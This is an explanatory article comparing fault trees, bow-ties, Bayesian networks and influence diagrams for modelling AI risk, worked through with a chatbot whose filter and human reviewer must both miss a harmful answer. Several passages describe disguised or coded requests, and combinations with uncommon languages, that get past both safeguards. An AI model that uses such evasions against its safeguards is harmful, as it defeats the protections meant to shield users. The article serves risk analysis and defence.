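# Bayesian networks and influence diagrams as alternatives to fault and event trees for AI risk

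## What are fault trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams?

Fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams are diagrams that analysts use to show how a harm can come about and to work out how likely it is. Fault trees and event trees come from aerospace and nuclear engineering, where engineers use them to break an accident into events that either happen or do not. Bayesian networks, which came out of artificial intelligence research in the 1980s, treat the same events as variables that depend on one another. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decisions and the value of their outcomes added. Researchers estimating the risks of advanced AI systems have used all four and have not agreed on which one suits this purpose.

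Every diagram can use the same small example, a company's chatbot. A harmful answer reaches a user if the model produces it and both an automatic filter and a human reviewer miss it. The filter and the reviewer are safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent or limit harm.

### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works back to its causes. In the chatbot example, the top event is that a harmful answer reaches a user. The analyst connects events to their causes through gates. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one does. The chatbot's top event needs an AND gate with three inputs, which are that the model produces the answer, the filter misses it and the reviewer misses it. The analyst can also break these inputs down further. For example, the filter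 might miss an answer because it is offline or because it processes the text but fails to detect the harm, and an OR gate would join these two causes. The events at which the analyst stops are called basic events. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together bring about the top event, none of which can be left out. The chatbot's tree then has two minimal cut sets, one for each way the filter can fail.

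A fault tree shows how events are logically related, and once each basic event has a probability, the tree can be used to calculate the probability of the top event. If the events are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, the probability at an AND gate is the product of its inputs' probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, and at an OR gate it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The result can depend heavily on whether the events are independent. Two safeguards that each fail once in a hundred tries will fail together once in ten thousand tries if their failures are unrelated, but once in a hundred if they always fail on the same tries. A fault tree also covers only one top event and the causes its author found credible, so it doesn't list everything that can go wrong.

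An event tree runs in the opposite direction from a fault tree, forward from one starting event. Here, the starting event is the model producing a harmful answer. The filter either catches the answer or misses it, and if the filter misses it, the reviewer either catches it or misses it. Of the three possible endings, harm occurs only in the one where both miss. Each branch has a probability conditional on everything earlier on its path, and the probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities along its path. The reviewer's probabilities therefore apply only to answers the filter missed, which may well be harder to catch.

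A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at the same central event, which gives it the shape of a bow tie. If the central event is that the model produces a harmful answer, the fault tree on the left shows the possible causes, such as a user finding wording that gets around the model's training, or the training never having covered the topic. The event tree on the right shows what could happen next, depending on how the filter and the reviewer respond.

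Engineers first used fault trees and event trees together on a large scale in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had started the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

Rasmussen's team had no accidents to count, because American plants of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a single case of melted fuel. The team drew event trees to lay out thousands of accident paths, each of which began with a failure inside the plant and ran through the success or failure of the systems meant to contain it. For those systems they drew fault trees, down to pumps, pipes, valves and the mistakes of operators and maintenance crews. They had data on such parts and mistakes, which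 let them estimate how often a whole system would fail even where nobody had recorded such a failure. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 each year for the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980. They also devoted an appendix to common mode failures (now usually called common cause failures), in which one condition disables several components at once, so they knew that multiplying the components' separate failure probabilities could understate the risk.

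Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes what followed in *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* (PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is the general name for this kind of work). Critics attacked the calculations so hard that in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers praised the methodology but found some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to an executive summary whose "soothing tones" passed over the uncertainty in the estimates. The NRC accepted their findings and told its staff to be careful with the technique. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Regulators then gradually returned to using risk assessment. The trees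 had been better at showing where a reactor was weak than at producing a number the public could rely on. It is reasonable to expect the same of any diagram of AI risk, because there is much less data on AI risk than there was on reactor valves.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain variables, with arrows running from some nodes to others. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is the second's parent. A variable can have more than two possible values, so the filter in the example could be working, degraded or offline.

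Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probabilities of its states for every combination of its parents' states. The table has one row if the node has no parents and eight rows if it has three yes-or-no parents, and each further yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows. The arrows can form any pattern without a cycle, which is a path that follows the arrows from a node back to itself.

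The tables and the arrows together fix the probability of every complete state of affairs, through one formula:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The left side is the probability that the first variable has the value x₁, the second has the value x₂, and so on. The right side uses the sign ∏, which means "multiply together", to give the product of one entry from each node's table.

The formula is a shortened form of the chain rule, which holds for any uncertain variables whatever. Put the variables in some order. The probability of a complete state of affairs is then the probability of the first value, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. For the chatbot, the chance that all three things go wrong is

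P(model produces the answer) × P(filter misses it | model produces it) × P(reviewer misses it | model produces it and filter misses it).

So far, this involves no assumptions. Suppose the analyst draws arrows from the model to the filter and to the reviewer, but none from the filter to the reviewer. The last factor then no longer includes the words "and filter misses it", because the filter is not one of the reviewer's parents.

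Leaving out the arrow between filter and reviewer makes that deletion. The analyst is then assuming that, once the model is known to have produced a harmful answer, learning that the filter missed it gives no further clue to whether the reviewer will miss it too. In general, given the values of its parents, a variable is independent of every variable that is not downstream of it. Including an arrow assumes much less, because the table behind it may hold the same numbers in every row, in which case the arrow makes no difference. The missing arrows are therefore the first place to look for a network's assumptions. The one between filter and reviewer looks doubtful, because an answer in coded wording might get past both for the same reason. An analyst who thinks so can add a node for coded wording with an arrow to each.

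Missing arrows also keep the number of probabilities manageable. A full description of 20 yes-or-no variables takes 1,048,575 separate probabilities, but 160 are enough if no variable has more than three parents.

The ban on cycles also follows from the chain rule, which requires an order in which parents come before their children. A graph with a cycle has no such order. This limits how well a plain network can model AI risk, which involves a lot of feedback. For example, more misuse leads a company to tighten its filter, and a tighter filter reduces misuse, but a plain network cannot include arrows in both directions. Modellers therefore use a time-sliced network, which repeats the variables for successive periods, so that misuse in one month affects the filter in the next.

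Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, named Bayesian networks in 1985 and wrote the standard early treatment, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, in 1988. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits him with both the networks and the later do-calculus, a set of rules for predicting what happens when someone deliberately changes a variable. The two are easy to confuse. The formula above requires only that the arrows correctly show which variables carry information about which others. Anyone who wants to predict what a new safeguard would achieve must also defend the claim that the arrows run from cause to effect.

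### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes are the uncertain variables of a Bayesian network, with their probability tables. A decision node lists a decision-maker's options. A value node gives a number for how good or bad each outcome is, in money, lives or some other unit.

Suppose the company is deciding whether to employ the human reviewer at all. The decision node has two options, and an arrow runs from it to the chance node for the reviewer missing the answer, since a reviewer who does not exist misses everything. The value node takes arrows from the decision, because reviewers cost money and slow the service down, and from the node for a harmful answer reaching a user. If the company has to choose before it learns anything more, each option d has the expected value

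EV(d) = Σ P(x | d) × V(x, d),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x, and V is the entry in the value node. The company picks the option with the highest figure.

An arrow into a decision node, unlike one into a chance node, shows what the decision-maker will know when choosing. If the company will see test results for the filter before deciding whether to hire the reviewer, an arrow runs from the results to the decision. The solution is then a policy, such as hiring the reviewer only if the results are bad.

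The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson set out influence diagrams in a 1981 paper, *Influence Diagrams*. Until then, analysts had relied on decision trees, which need a separate branch for every combination of choices and outcomes and soon become too large to fit on a page. The influence diagram is slightly older than the Bayesian network, although textbooks now tend to introduce it as an extension of one. In Analytica, a modelling program that some AI risk researchers have used, the term is looser and covers any graph of linked quantities, with or without a decision.

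### Why the choice of diagram matters now

Choosing among these diagrams was long a matter for specialists, but European law has given it wider importance. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance by other means. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

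In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, signatories commit to modelling each systemic risk they have identified. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Under Measure 3.3, signatories will "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and build on scenarios written beforehand. The measure doesn't name any such method. Measure 3.2, on testing models, lists examples ranging from question sets to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so the drafters were willing to give specifics where they had them. Under Measure 3.4, signatories then estimate the probability and severity of the harm in almost any format, from a single word such as "moderate" to a probability distribution. Under this wording, three companies could submit a fault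 tree, a Bayesian network and a few written scenarios with a score attached, and all could claim to have complied.

The research community has no settled answer to offer a regulator either. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They list fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks, influence diagrams and chain event graphs (a relative of the event tree) among the candidates, and report no consensus on which formalism best suits which class of AI risk. The workshop was too small to be a survey of the field, but leading proponents of two rival approaches, one built on step-by-step attack scenarios and the other on Bayesian networks, co-wrote the paper, so the finding is hard to attribute to partisanship. Jackson and colleagues add that if several groups model the same scenario with different structures, comparing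 the results becomes a separate problem.

The disagreement affects the numbers as well as the diagrams, because modellers treat dependence differently. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten parameters has 45. Most current models of AI risk treat all such pairs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues, who make this point about pairs, consider rarely justified. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticises published attempts to quantify AI risk for much the same reason. The mistake can occur in any of the diagrams. A Bayesian network with no arrow or shared parent between the filter and the reviewer is as falsely reassuring as a fault tree that multiplies their failure rates, although a critic can at least point to where the network needs an arrow.

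## How is a fault tree or bow-tie diagram converted into a Bayesian network?

An analyst can convert an existing fault tree into a Bayesian network by a procedure mechanical enough for software to carry out. Bobbio and Portinale (1999) described the procedure in *Comparing fault trees and bayesian networks for dependability analysis*. The journal version, *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees into Bayesian networks* (Bobbio and Portinale, 2001), has 880 citations in Scopus. The steps below follow a third paper by the same researchers, Portinale and Bobbio (2013), which they first presented in 1999.

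### The steps

1. Make a node without parents for each basic event, and give it that event's probability.
2. If a basic event appears in several places in the tree, make only one node for it.
3. Make one node for each gate together with the event that the gate produces.
4. Draw arrows from each gate's inputs to the gate's node, following the lines of the tree.
5. Fill in the gate node's conditional probability table with 0s and 1s, according to the type of gate.

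For a gate with two inputs, the tables are as follows.

| First input | Second input | Probability that an AND gate's output occurs | Probability that an OR gate's output occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not occur | does not occur | 0 | 0 |
| does not occur | occurs | 0 | 1 |
| occurs | does not occur | 0 | 1 |
| occurs | occurs | 1 | 1 |

Some trees also contain a "k out of n" gate, whose output occurs if at least k of its n inputs do. Its table has a 1 in every row where k or more parents have occurred and a 0 everywhere else. The analyst only has to name the gate type, and the software can write the table.

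These tables contain only 0s and 1s, so the states of a gate node's parents determine the node's own state. All the uncertainty in a converted tree therefore comes from the basic events.

The second step keeps a shared cause from being treated as two independent events. Suppose an outage with a probability of 0.01 would take down both the chatbot's filter and the screen on which the reviewer reads answers. The outage appears twice in the fault tree, once under each safeguard. An analyst who calculated the two branches separately and multiplied them would count the outage as 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, although the probability that it defeats both safeguards is 0.01. Good fault-tree software avoids this error by simplifying the logic first. The network avoids it by representing the outage as one node with an arrow to each safeguard.

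The chatbot's tree is simple enough to convert by hand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model produces a harmful answer to one request in 100, the filter misses one harmful answer in ten, and the reviewer misses one in five. The network has three nodes without parents, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, each with an arrow to a fourth node for a harmful answer reaching a user. The fourth node's AND table has eight rows, and only the row where all three failures occur contains a 1.

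This network differs slightly from the earlier one, in which arrows ran from the model to the filter and the reviewer. Here the filter's node has no parents, so its 0.1 must be the probability that the filter *would* miss a harmful answer if it received one. This meaning is usually implicit in fault trees, but anyone converting one should state it, because the next person to edit the network may read the 0.1 as the filter's failure rate over all traffic.

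### Why the two diagrams must agree

The network's formula multiplies one entry from each node's table. In a converted tree, the basic events contribute their probabilities and the gates contribute only 0s and 1s. Consider a state of affairs that contradicts the gates, such as a harmful answer reaching a user although the filter caught it. One of its factors is 0, so its probability is 0. For each combination of basic events, exactly one state of affairs is consistent with all the gates, and there every gate contributes a factor of 1. What remains is the product of the basic events' probabilities, so

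P(top event) = Σ P(b₁) × P(b₂) × … × P(bₙ),

where each b is a basic event either occurring or not occurring, and the sum runs over every combination that makes the top event occur. That sum is also what a fault tree's top-event probability means when the basic events are independent. The two diagrams therefore agree for every tree made of these gates, however large it is.

In the chatbot's case there are eight combinations, and only one of them leads to the top event. Its probability is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or two requests in 10,000, in both diagrams. An OR gate with two inputs has three combinations that count, and they add up to the usual formula for an OR gate:

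p₁p₂ + p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Dynamic fault trees need a time-sliced network because their gates can depend on the order in which parts fail or on a spare part taking over. *Bayesian Belief Networks in Reliability* (Portinale, 2012) describes a program called RADYBAN that converts them automatically, one gate at a time.

### Two worked examples from computing

Bobbio and Portinale tested the method on a computer with several processors, local and shared memories, mirrored disks and a single bus (which carries data between the parts). They used the Bayesian network to obtain the quantities engineers normally take from a fault tree, such as the system's reliability and how critical each component is.

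Portinale and Bobbio worked through a real industrial controller in more detail. Three channels process the same signal, and a voter outputs the result that at least two of them agree on. Each channel has an input unit, a processor, an output unit and a bus. Three further buses carry copies of the inputs between channels, so each processor can take a majority vote on the inputs it receives. The voter and two power supplies bring the total to 18 components. The controller fails if the voter fails, if both power supplies fail, or if at least two channels fail.

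A component that fails at a constant rate λ per hour has failed by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). After 400,000 hours (about 46 years) of continuous running, this probability is about 0.026 for the voter, 0.126 for a power supply and 0.175 for a processor. The tree's 59 minimal cut sets are the voter alone and 58 pairs of components. The probability that the controller has failed by then is 0.22053.

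The last gate is easy to check by hand. Both power supplies have failed with probability 0.0159, the voter with probability 0.02605, and at least two channels with probability 0.18674. These branches have no components in common, so the OR formula applies and gives

1 − (1 − 0.0159)(1 − 0.02605)(1 − 0.18674) ≈ 0.2205.

The network also gives the probability that each component is faulty, given that the controller has failed. For the voter this is 0.11812. A faulty voter always causes the controller to fail, so this figure equals the voter's prior probability of being faulty, 0.02605, divided by the probability of the top event. The network's probability for the top event must therefore also be about 0.2205.

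For most other components, the calculation takes more than one division, and the result can be surprising. At the outset, an input unit is slightly more likely to be faulty than an output unit, at 0.106 against 0.093. After a failure the order reverses, at 0.172 against 0.204, because the controller has more protection against bad inputs. A repair crew should therefore check the output units first. These probabilities can also be calculated from the fault tree, as Portinale and Bobbio partly concede, but fault-tree programs of the time generally reported only the probabilities from before the failure.

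### Converting a bow-tie

The event tree on the right-hand side of a bow-tie needs its own conversion rules. *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2013) supplied them for chemical plants. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches* (Khakzad Rostami, 2012), contains a version of the same study. It converts the fault-tree half by Bobbio and Portinale's method and takes most of the event-tree rules from a 2005 paper on train derailments by Bearfield and Marsh.

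Each barrier in the event tree becomes a node with two states, working and failed. The endings of the event tree become states of a single consequence node. An arrow runs from the top event to the consequence node, joining the two halves of the bow-tie. The consequence node also gets a "safe" state for the case where the top event never happens. An event tree doesn't need this state because it starts from the top event, but a network has to cover every case.

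Whether to draw the other arrows depends on the probabilities. A barrier has an arrow to a later barrier only if the later one's chance of failing changes with whether the earlier one worked. A barrier has an arrow to the consequence node only if it affects the outcome, and the top event has an arrow to a barrier only if it changes that barrier's chance of failing. In Khakzad Rostami's small example, petrol leaks and may ignite. A leak causes a pool fire if it ignites and a vapour cloud if it doesn't, and the outcome is safe if there is no leak. If sparks are equally likely with or without a leak, no arrow runs from the leak to the ignition. If the escaping petrol generates static electricity, which makes a spark more likely, the analyst has to draw that arrow.

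Suppose the chatbot's bow-tie has one more barrier. After a harmful answer reaches a user, the company tries to take down any copies posted online, and this fails three times in ten. The central event is now the fault tree's top event, which has a probability of 0.0002. The consequence node has two parents and three states.

| Harmful answer reaches a user | Takedown | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
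| yes | fails | the answer spreads | 0.0002 × 0.3 = 0.00006 |
| yes | works | the answer is contained | 0.0002 × 0.7 = 0.00014 |
| no | either | safe | 0.9998 |

The event tree gives the same first two figures. No arrow runs from the top event to the takedown node, because the example assumes the takedown team fails 30% of the time regardless of earlier events.

The larger case in the thesis is an accident at a factory in Bellwood, Illinois, in June 2006, which killed one person and injured two. A tank of flammable solvents overheated, vapour spilled over the side, and something ignited it. In Khakzad Rostami's bow-tie, the top event happens if the temperature controls and the ventilation both fail. Three barriers follow (no spark, a sprinkler and an alarm), giving eight possible outcomes. The alarm fails with probability 0.0013 if the vapour has ignited but 0.225 if it hasn't, so the alarm's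 node needs an arrow from the ignition node. The probability of a fire with moderate damage and few deaths is 0.000323, and that of the worst outcome, a fire with heavy damage and many deaths, is about 1.75 in 100 million. Khakzad Rostami ran the network in the commercial program HUGIN, and it gave the same probabilities as the bow-tie.

After that check, he gave the network four years of invented incident records. The probability of the worst outcome rose by four orders of magnitude, although the records included no such fire. Because the records were invented, the exercise only demonstrates the calculation and is not evidence about the factory.

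Khakzad Rostami also argues that a bow-tie cannot represent a barrier whose reliability depends on the top event. The diagram cannot show this dependence, but a carefully chosen barrier probability can account for it, because an event tree applies only after the top event has happened. If leaking petrol makes sparks more likely, the analyst can use the higher probability of sparks in the event tree and get the right chance of a fire. The network also needs the probability of sparks when nothing has leaked, and supplying both makes it harder to use the wrong one by accident.

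The chatbot example has the same problem. A harmful answer reaches a user only if the reviewer has missed it, so the takedown team deals only with answers that a person has already failed to recognise as harmful. A failure rate of 0.3 taken from all past takedowns, including the obvious cases, would be too low, and the conversion would copy it into the network unchanged.

### What the conversion leaves unchanged

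A newly converted network makes the same assumptions as the tree, including that the basic events are independent. If the filter and the reviewer tend to miss the same answers, both diagrams still give 0.0002. People may also trust the network more, because they may assume that someone who chose a Bayesian network has thought about how the safeguards depend on one another.

The solvent tank shows how much this can matter. The thesis's component figures imply that the automatic and manual temperature controls fail together with probability 0.0225 and that the ventilation fails with probability 0.0745. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.0017 that vapour escapes. One of the four ways the ventilation can fail is inadequate capacity, a basic event with probability 0.015. But the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident, found that even a working ventilation system would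 have been too small for the amount of vapour that a boiling tank gives off. If that holds whenever the temperature controls fail, the ventilation gives no protection against overheating, and vapour escapes with probability 0.0225, about 13 times the figure that the bow-tie and the network both give. The thesis reports the Board's finding, but both diagrams still treat inadequate capacity as an independent event.

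An analyst can correct this in the network by drawing an arrow from the temperature controls to the ventilation and changing the table. Portinale and Bobbio made the same kind of edit to their controller's network. They added arrows from the power supplies to the processors because a faulty power supply can send too much voltage to the processors and damage them. A conversion program could not have drawn those arrows from the original fault tree, because they depend on knowledge of how power supplies fail that the tree did not contain.

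Events that the tree leaves out are harder to spot, because there is no node to examine. Suppose the company also sells access to its model through a programming interface, where no human reviews the answers. If the fault tree covers only the chatbot, the converted network has no node for the interface. The total then leaves out any harm that occurs through the interface, and a reviewer who checked every table in the network would not find the omission.

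It is therefore sensible to convert the tree unchanged first and check that the network gives the same top-event probability, as Khakzad Rostami did. Any later difference in the result then comes from a particular edit, and whoever made it can be asked to defend it. Building the network from scratch would mix transcription errors with real changes of opinion.

### Why the reverse conversion is harder

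Every ordinary fault tree can be converted into a Bayesian network, but a Bayesian network has no single corresponding fault tree. A fault tree needs a top event, so a network with several outcomes of interest, such as harm to a user, a leak of private data and a long interruption of service, would need a separate tree for each. Nodes with more than two states also have to be split into mutually exclusive yes-or-no events, and AND and OR gates alone cannot enforce that exclusivity.

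The tables are a further obstacle, because most of them do not represent gates. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) describes a three-component system that works with probability 0.9 when all three components are working and 0.4 when only the first has failed. No arrangement of AND and OR gates on those three components gives such numbers, since a gate's output is certain once its inputs are known. Portinale gives a simpler case, a backup arrangement with a "coverage factor" between 0 and 1. At 1 the node is an AND gate, so the system fails only if both components do. At 0 it is an OR gate, so either failure is enough, and at values in between it is neither kind of gate.

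An analyst can still force such a table into a tree by inventing basic events to supply the missing uncertainty, but more than one tree will fit. In the example from Wilson and colleagues, when the other two components are working, the system fails with probability 0.1 if the first component works and 0.6 if it doesn't. One tree could contain a hidden fault with probability 0.1 that causes the system to fail by itself, and a second with probability 5/9 that does so only if the first component has also failed. The chance of system failure without the first component is then 1 − 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.6, as required. Another tree, with a NOT gate added, could use one hidden fault with probability 0.1 that matters only while the first component works, and a different one with probability 0.6 that matters only after it has failed.

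Both trees reproduce the table exactly, but they imply different repairs. In the first tree, removing the hidden fault, which has probability 0.1, makes the system safer whether or not the component is working. In the second, removing the fault with probability 0.1 does not help if the component has already failed. Records of which components failed, and whether the system also failed, could not show which tree was right.

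Portinale and Bobbio conclude that the idea of a minimal cut set also stops making sense once a table contains entries such as 0.4, because a group of failures may then make the top event more likely without making it certain. They propose ranking complete diagnoses instead, which label every component as working or faulty. In the original controller, the 11 most probable diagnoses correspond to the 11 most probable minimal cut sets. In the 18th, all three processors are faulty and everything else is working, with a probability of 0.00963 given that the controller has failed. This diagnosis is not a minimal cut set, because any two faulty processors would have been enough to cause the failure.

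## What can a Bayesian network represent that a fault tree cannot?

A Bayesian network converted directly from a fault tree gives the same answers as the tree, so any gain comes from what the analyst adds afterwards. Portinale and Bobbio argue for networks because they can represent dependent failures, components with more than two states, and uncertain gates, and because they allow reasoning from an observed failure back to its causes. Time-sliced networks can also represent feedback. For one yes-or-no outcome at one moment, a fault tree with some extra events can usually do the same job, so the "cannot" in this section's title is too strong for much of what follows. The differences are mostly in how much work the tree takes and how easily a reader can see its assumptions.

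### Common causes

In the converted network for the chatbot, the filter's misses and the reviewer's misses were unrelated. Now suppose that one request in ten is disguised (event C), for example in coded wording that carries over into the answer. Disguise makes harmful answers harder for both safeguards to spot, but we assume for now that it does not affect how often the model produces them.

| | Disguised (probability 0.1) | Not disguised (probability 0.9) | All requests |
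|---|---|---|---|
| Filter would miss | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Reviewer would miss | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Both would miss | 0.3575 | 0.0075 | 0.0425 |

The separate miss rates are still 0.1 and 0.2, as before. The joint rate is now

0.1 × 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0425,

where multiplying the separate rates gives 0.02. The probability of the top event rises from 0.0002 to 0.000425. A company that tested each safeguard on its own would have no way of noticing, because the difference lies entirely in whether the two miss the same answers.

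The probability of the top event rises further if disguise also makes the model more likely to produce a harmful answer. Suppose the model does so for 5.5% of disguised requests and 0.5% of the others, which still averages one in 100. The top event's probability is then 0.002, ten times the original figure, although the safeguards still fail on 10% and 20% of a test set in which one answer in ten is disguised. The rest of this section assumes that disguise affects only the safeguards.

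In the network, the change takes one new node for C, with arrows to the filter and the reviewer, and a second row in each of their tables. A fault tree can hold the same information if the analyst enters C as a repeated event. Let the filter miss an answer if an ordinary miss occurs (probability 0.05), or if C occurs *and* the disguise defeats the filter (probability f). Without C, only the ordinary miss is possible, so the rate is 0.05. With C, the rate has to be 0.55, so

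1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − f) = 0.55, which gives f = 0.526.

The same calculation for the reviewer gives a probability of 0.15 for an ordinary miss and 0.588 for a defeat by disguise. With C entered as the same event under both safeguards, the tree's top event has a probability of exactly 0.000425. This construction would also model a power supply that damages the processors when it fails, which Portinale and Bobbio claim a fault tree cannot do.

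Safety engineers have long included shared causes of failure in fault trees. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, analysed safety systems with duplicated channels, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. They split each channel's failure rate into a part for independent failures and a part for failures that affect all channels together, which was between 2% and 10% of the rate in their cases. Their tree for two channels has nine basic events, three of which represent shared failures and appear under both channels. They compared the tree with three other methods, none of them a Bayesian network, and all four gave very similar results. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes software that generates fault trees with common causes the analyst has defined, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine.

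Both diagrams need six probabilities here, but the network's are easier to obtain. A tester can measure the network's 0.55 directly by feeding disguised answers to the filter. The tree instead needs 0.526, the chance that disguise defeats the filter on an answer it would otherwise have caught. Nobody can measure that chance directly, and it changes whenever the 0.05 does. The tree also needs a NOT gate if the shared condition helps one safeguard, as it would if odd wording made reviewers read more carefully.

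The network also makes the dependence easier to see, because two arrows leave the node for C. In a large tree, the two appearances of C may be pages apart. The tree's two gates still have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, so anyone who multiplies them by hand gets the same wrong answer as before.

Tolo and Andrews (2025) offer a different defence of trees in *Modelling complexity in system safety*. They keep the fault tree and attach a small table of joint probabilities to any group of dependent events, so the analyst does not have to name the cause of the dependence. For the chatbot, the table would give a probability of 0.0425 that both safeguards fail, 0.0575 that only the filter fails, 0.1575 that only the reviewer fails and 0.7425 that neither fails. These figures can come from data or from a separate model of that group. One of their examples is a component that takes over the load of two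 others when they fail, and is then more likely to fail itself. The method also works for dependence between whole branches of a tree, or between separate trees. It suits a company that knows its safeguards fail together but does not know why. It is less useful for deciding what to fix, because the table does not identify disguised requests as the cause.

### Components with more than two states

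Portinale and Bobbio's example is an electrical component that can work, fail open (no current passes) or fail short (current passes where it should not). One kind of failure may shut a system down safely while the other leaves it running dangerously. Similarly, a content filter that crashes may let every answer through, which endangers users, or block every answer, which only annoys them.

In a Bayesian network, the filter is one node with three states. Suppose it passes everything with probability 0.02, blocks everything with probability 0.01 and otherwise works. The node is always in exactly one of these states. In a fault tree, the two failures would be separate basic events, and if the tree treats them as independent, both can happen together with probability 0.0002. Portinale and Bobbio point out that the analyst would have to add a non-standard "exclusive or" gate to rule this out.

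Brissaud and Oliveira, who used fault trees and were not arguing for Bayesian networks, describe the same weakness. In their tree, a channel that has already failed in one way can still fail in another, and they warn that this may overstate the probability of the top event if there are many ways to fail.

The analyst can work around this by making the first event "the filter has crashed", with probability 0.03, and the second "a crashed filter passes everything", with probability 2/3. The filter passes everything if both events occur, and blocks everything if only the first occurs. These outcomes have probabilities 0.02 and 0.01 and cannot occur together, but the tree needs a NOT gate to represent the second. A component with ten states would need nine such events, and the resulting tree would be correct but tedious to read.

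An analyst often doesn't need the extra states. If the top event is that a harmful answer reaches a user, a filter that blocks everything doesn't contribute to it, and the tree can leave that state out. The extra states are useful when one diagram has to cover several outcomes, such as harm to users and loss of service, or when intermediate states matter. In Portinale's model of an electricity grid, for example, each line is normal, overloaded or out of service, and an overloaded line is more likely to fail than a normal one. Treating overloaded lines as either working or failed would leave out the mechanism by which one failure leads to the next.

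### Uncertain gates and the noisy-OR

Real systems don't always follow the strict logic of AND and OR gates. Portinale and Bobbio suppose that their industrial controller can borrow a third power supply, shared with other equipment and free 30% of the time. If both of its own supplies fail, the controller fails with probability 0.7. To represent this in a Bayesian network, the analyst writes 0.7 in the probability table where the converted fault tree had a 1.

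Filling in a whole table this way soon becomes impractical, because a node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (Zheng, Yao and Chen, 2022) is about tables too large for a computer's memory. The noisy-OR rule fills in the table from one number per parent.

The rule follows from a simple picture of how causes work. Suppose that cause i, when it is present and nothing else is, produces the effect with probability pᵢ. Something therefore blocks it with probability 1 − pᵢ. Now assume that whatever blocks one cause has no bearing on whether another is blocked. The effect fails to appear only if every cause that is present is blocked, and the probability of that is the product of the separate blocking probabilities. So

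P(effect) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ),

with the product taken over the causes that are present. If every pᵢ is 1, this is an ordinary OR gate.

The formula gives zero when no listed cause is present, which is rarely realistic. Modellers therefore add a "leak" probability l for everything they have not listed:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − l) ∏ (1 − pᵢ).

The chatbot's filter already follows this rule, with a leak of 0.05 and a probability of 0.526 for disguise. Suppose an answer in a less common language would defeat it with probability 0.3, and a very long answer with probability 0.2. An answer that is disguised, foreign and long then gets through with probability

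1 − 0.95 × 0.474 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.748.

Four numbers are enough for all eight rows of the table, and with ten causes 11 numbers would fill the 1,024 rows.

The derivation also shows how to build a noisy-OR as a fault tree. Each cause goes into an AND gate with its own independent event, "this cause is not blocked", and the AND gates and the leak all feed one OR gate. The repeated-event tree for disguised requests has this structure. A noisy-OR is therefore shorthand for this kind of fault tree, and using one in a network only saves the work of drawing the gates.

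The rule may not hold for a given safeguard. It gives a miss rate of 0.685 for an answer that is both disguised and in a less common language. The real figure could be 0.95 if the filter's developers trained it on coded English and on plain text in other languages, but never on the two together. Accidents would rarely produce that combination, but an attacker who discovers it will use it every time, so for AI misuse the independence assumption can fail in the cases that matter most.

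The noisy-OR rule also cannot represent a backup, because it lets each cause act alone. Portinale and Bobbio run into this problem when they extend their controller. They give each power supply three states (working, over-voltage and dead) and use a version of noisy-OR for graded states to calculate the effect on the processors. An over-voltage in one supply damages a processor with probability 2/3, and an over-voltage in both does so with probability 1 − (1/3)² = 0.889, which is reasonable enough. But they also set to 1 the probability that a dead supply disables a processor, so one dead supply disables all three processors and with them the whole controller, which was designed to run on either supply alone. The table needs a row in which one supply is dead, the other is working and the processors are fine. No choice of noisy-OR numbers can produce that row while two dead supplies still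 disable the processors.

### Reasoning back from a harm to its cause

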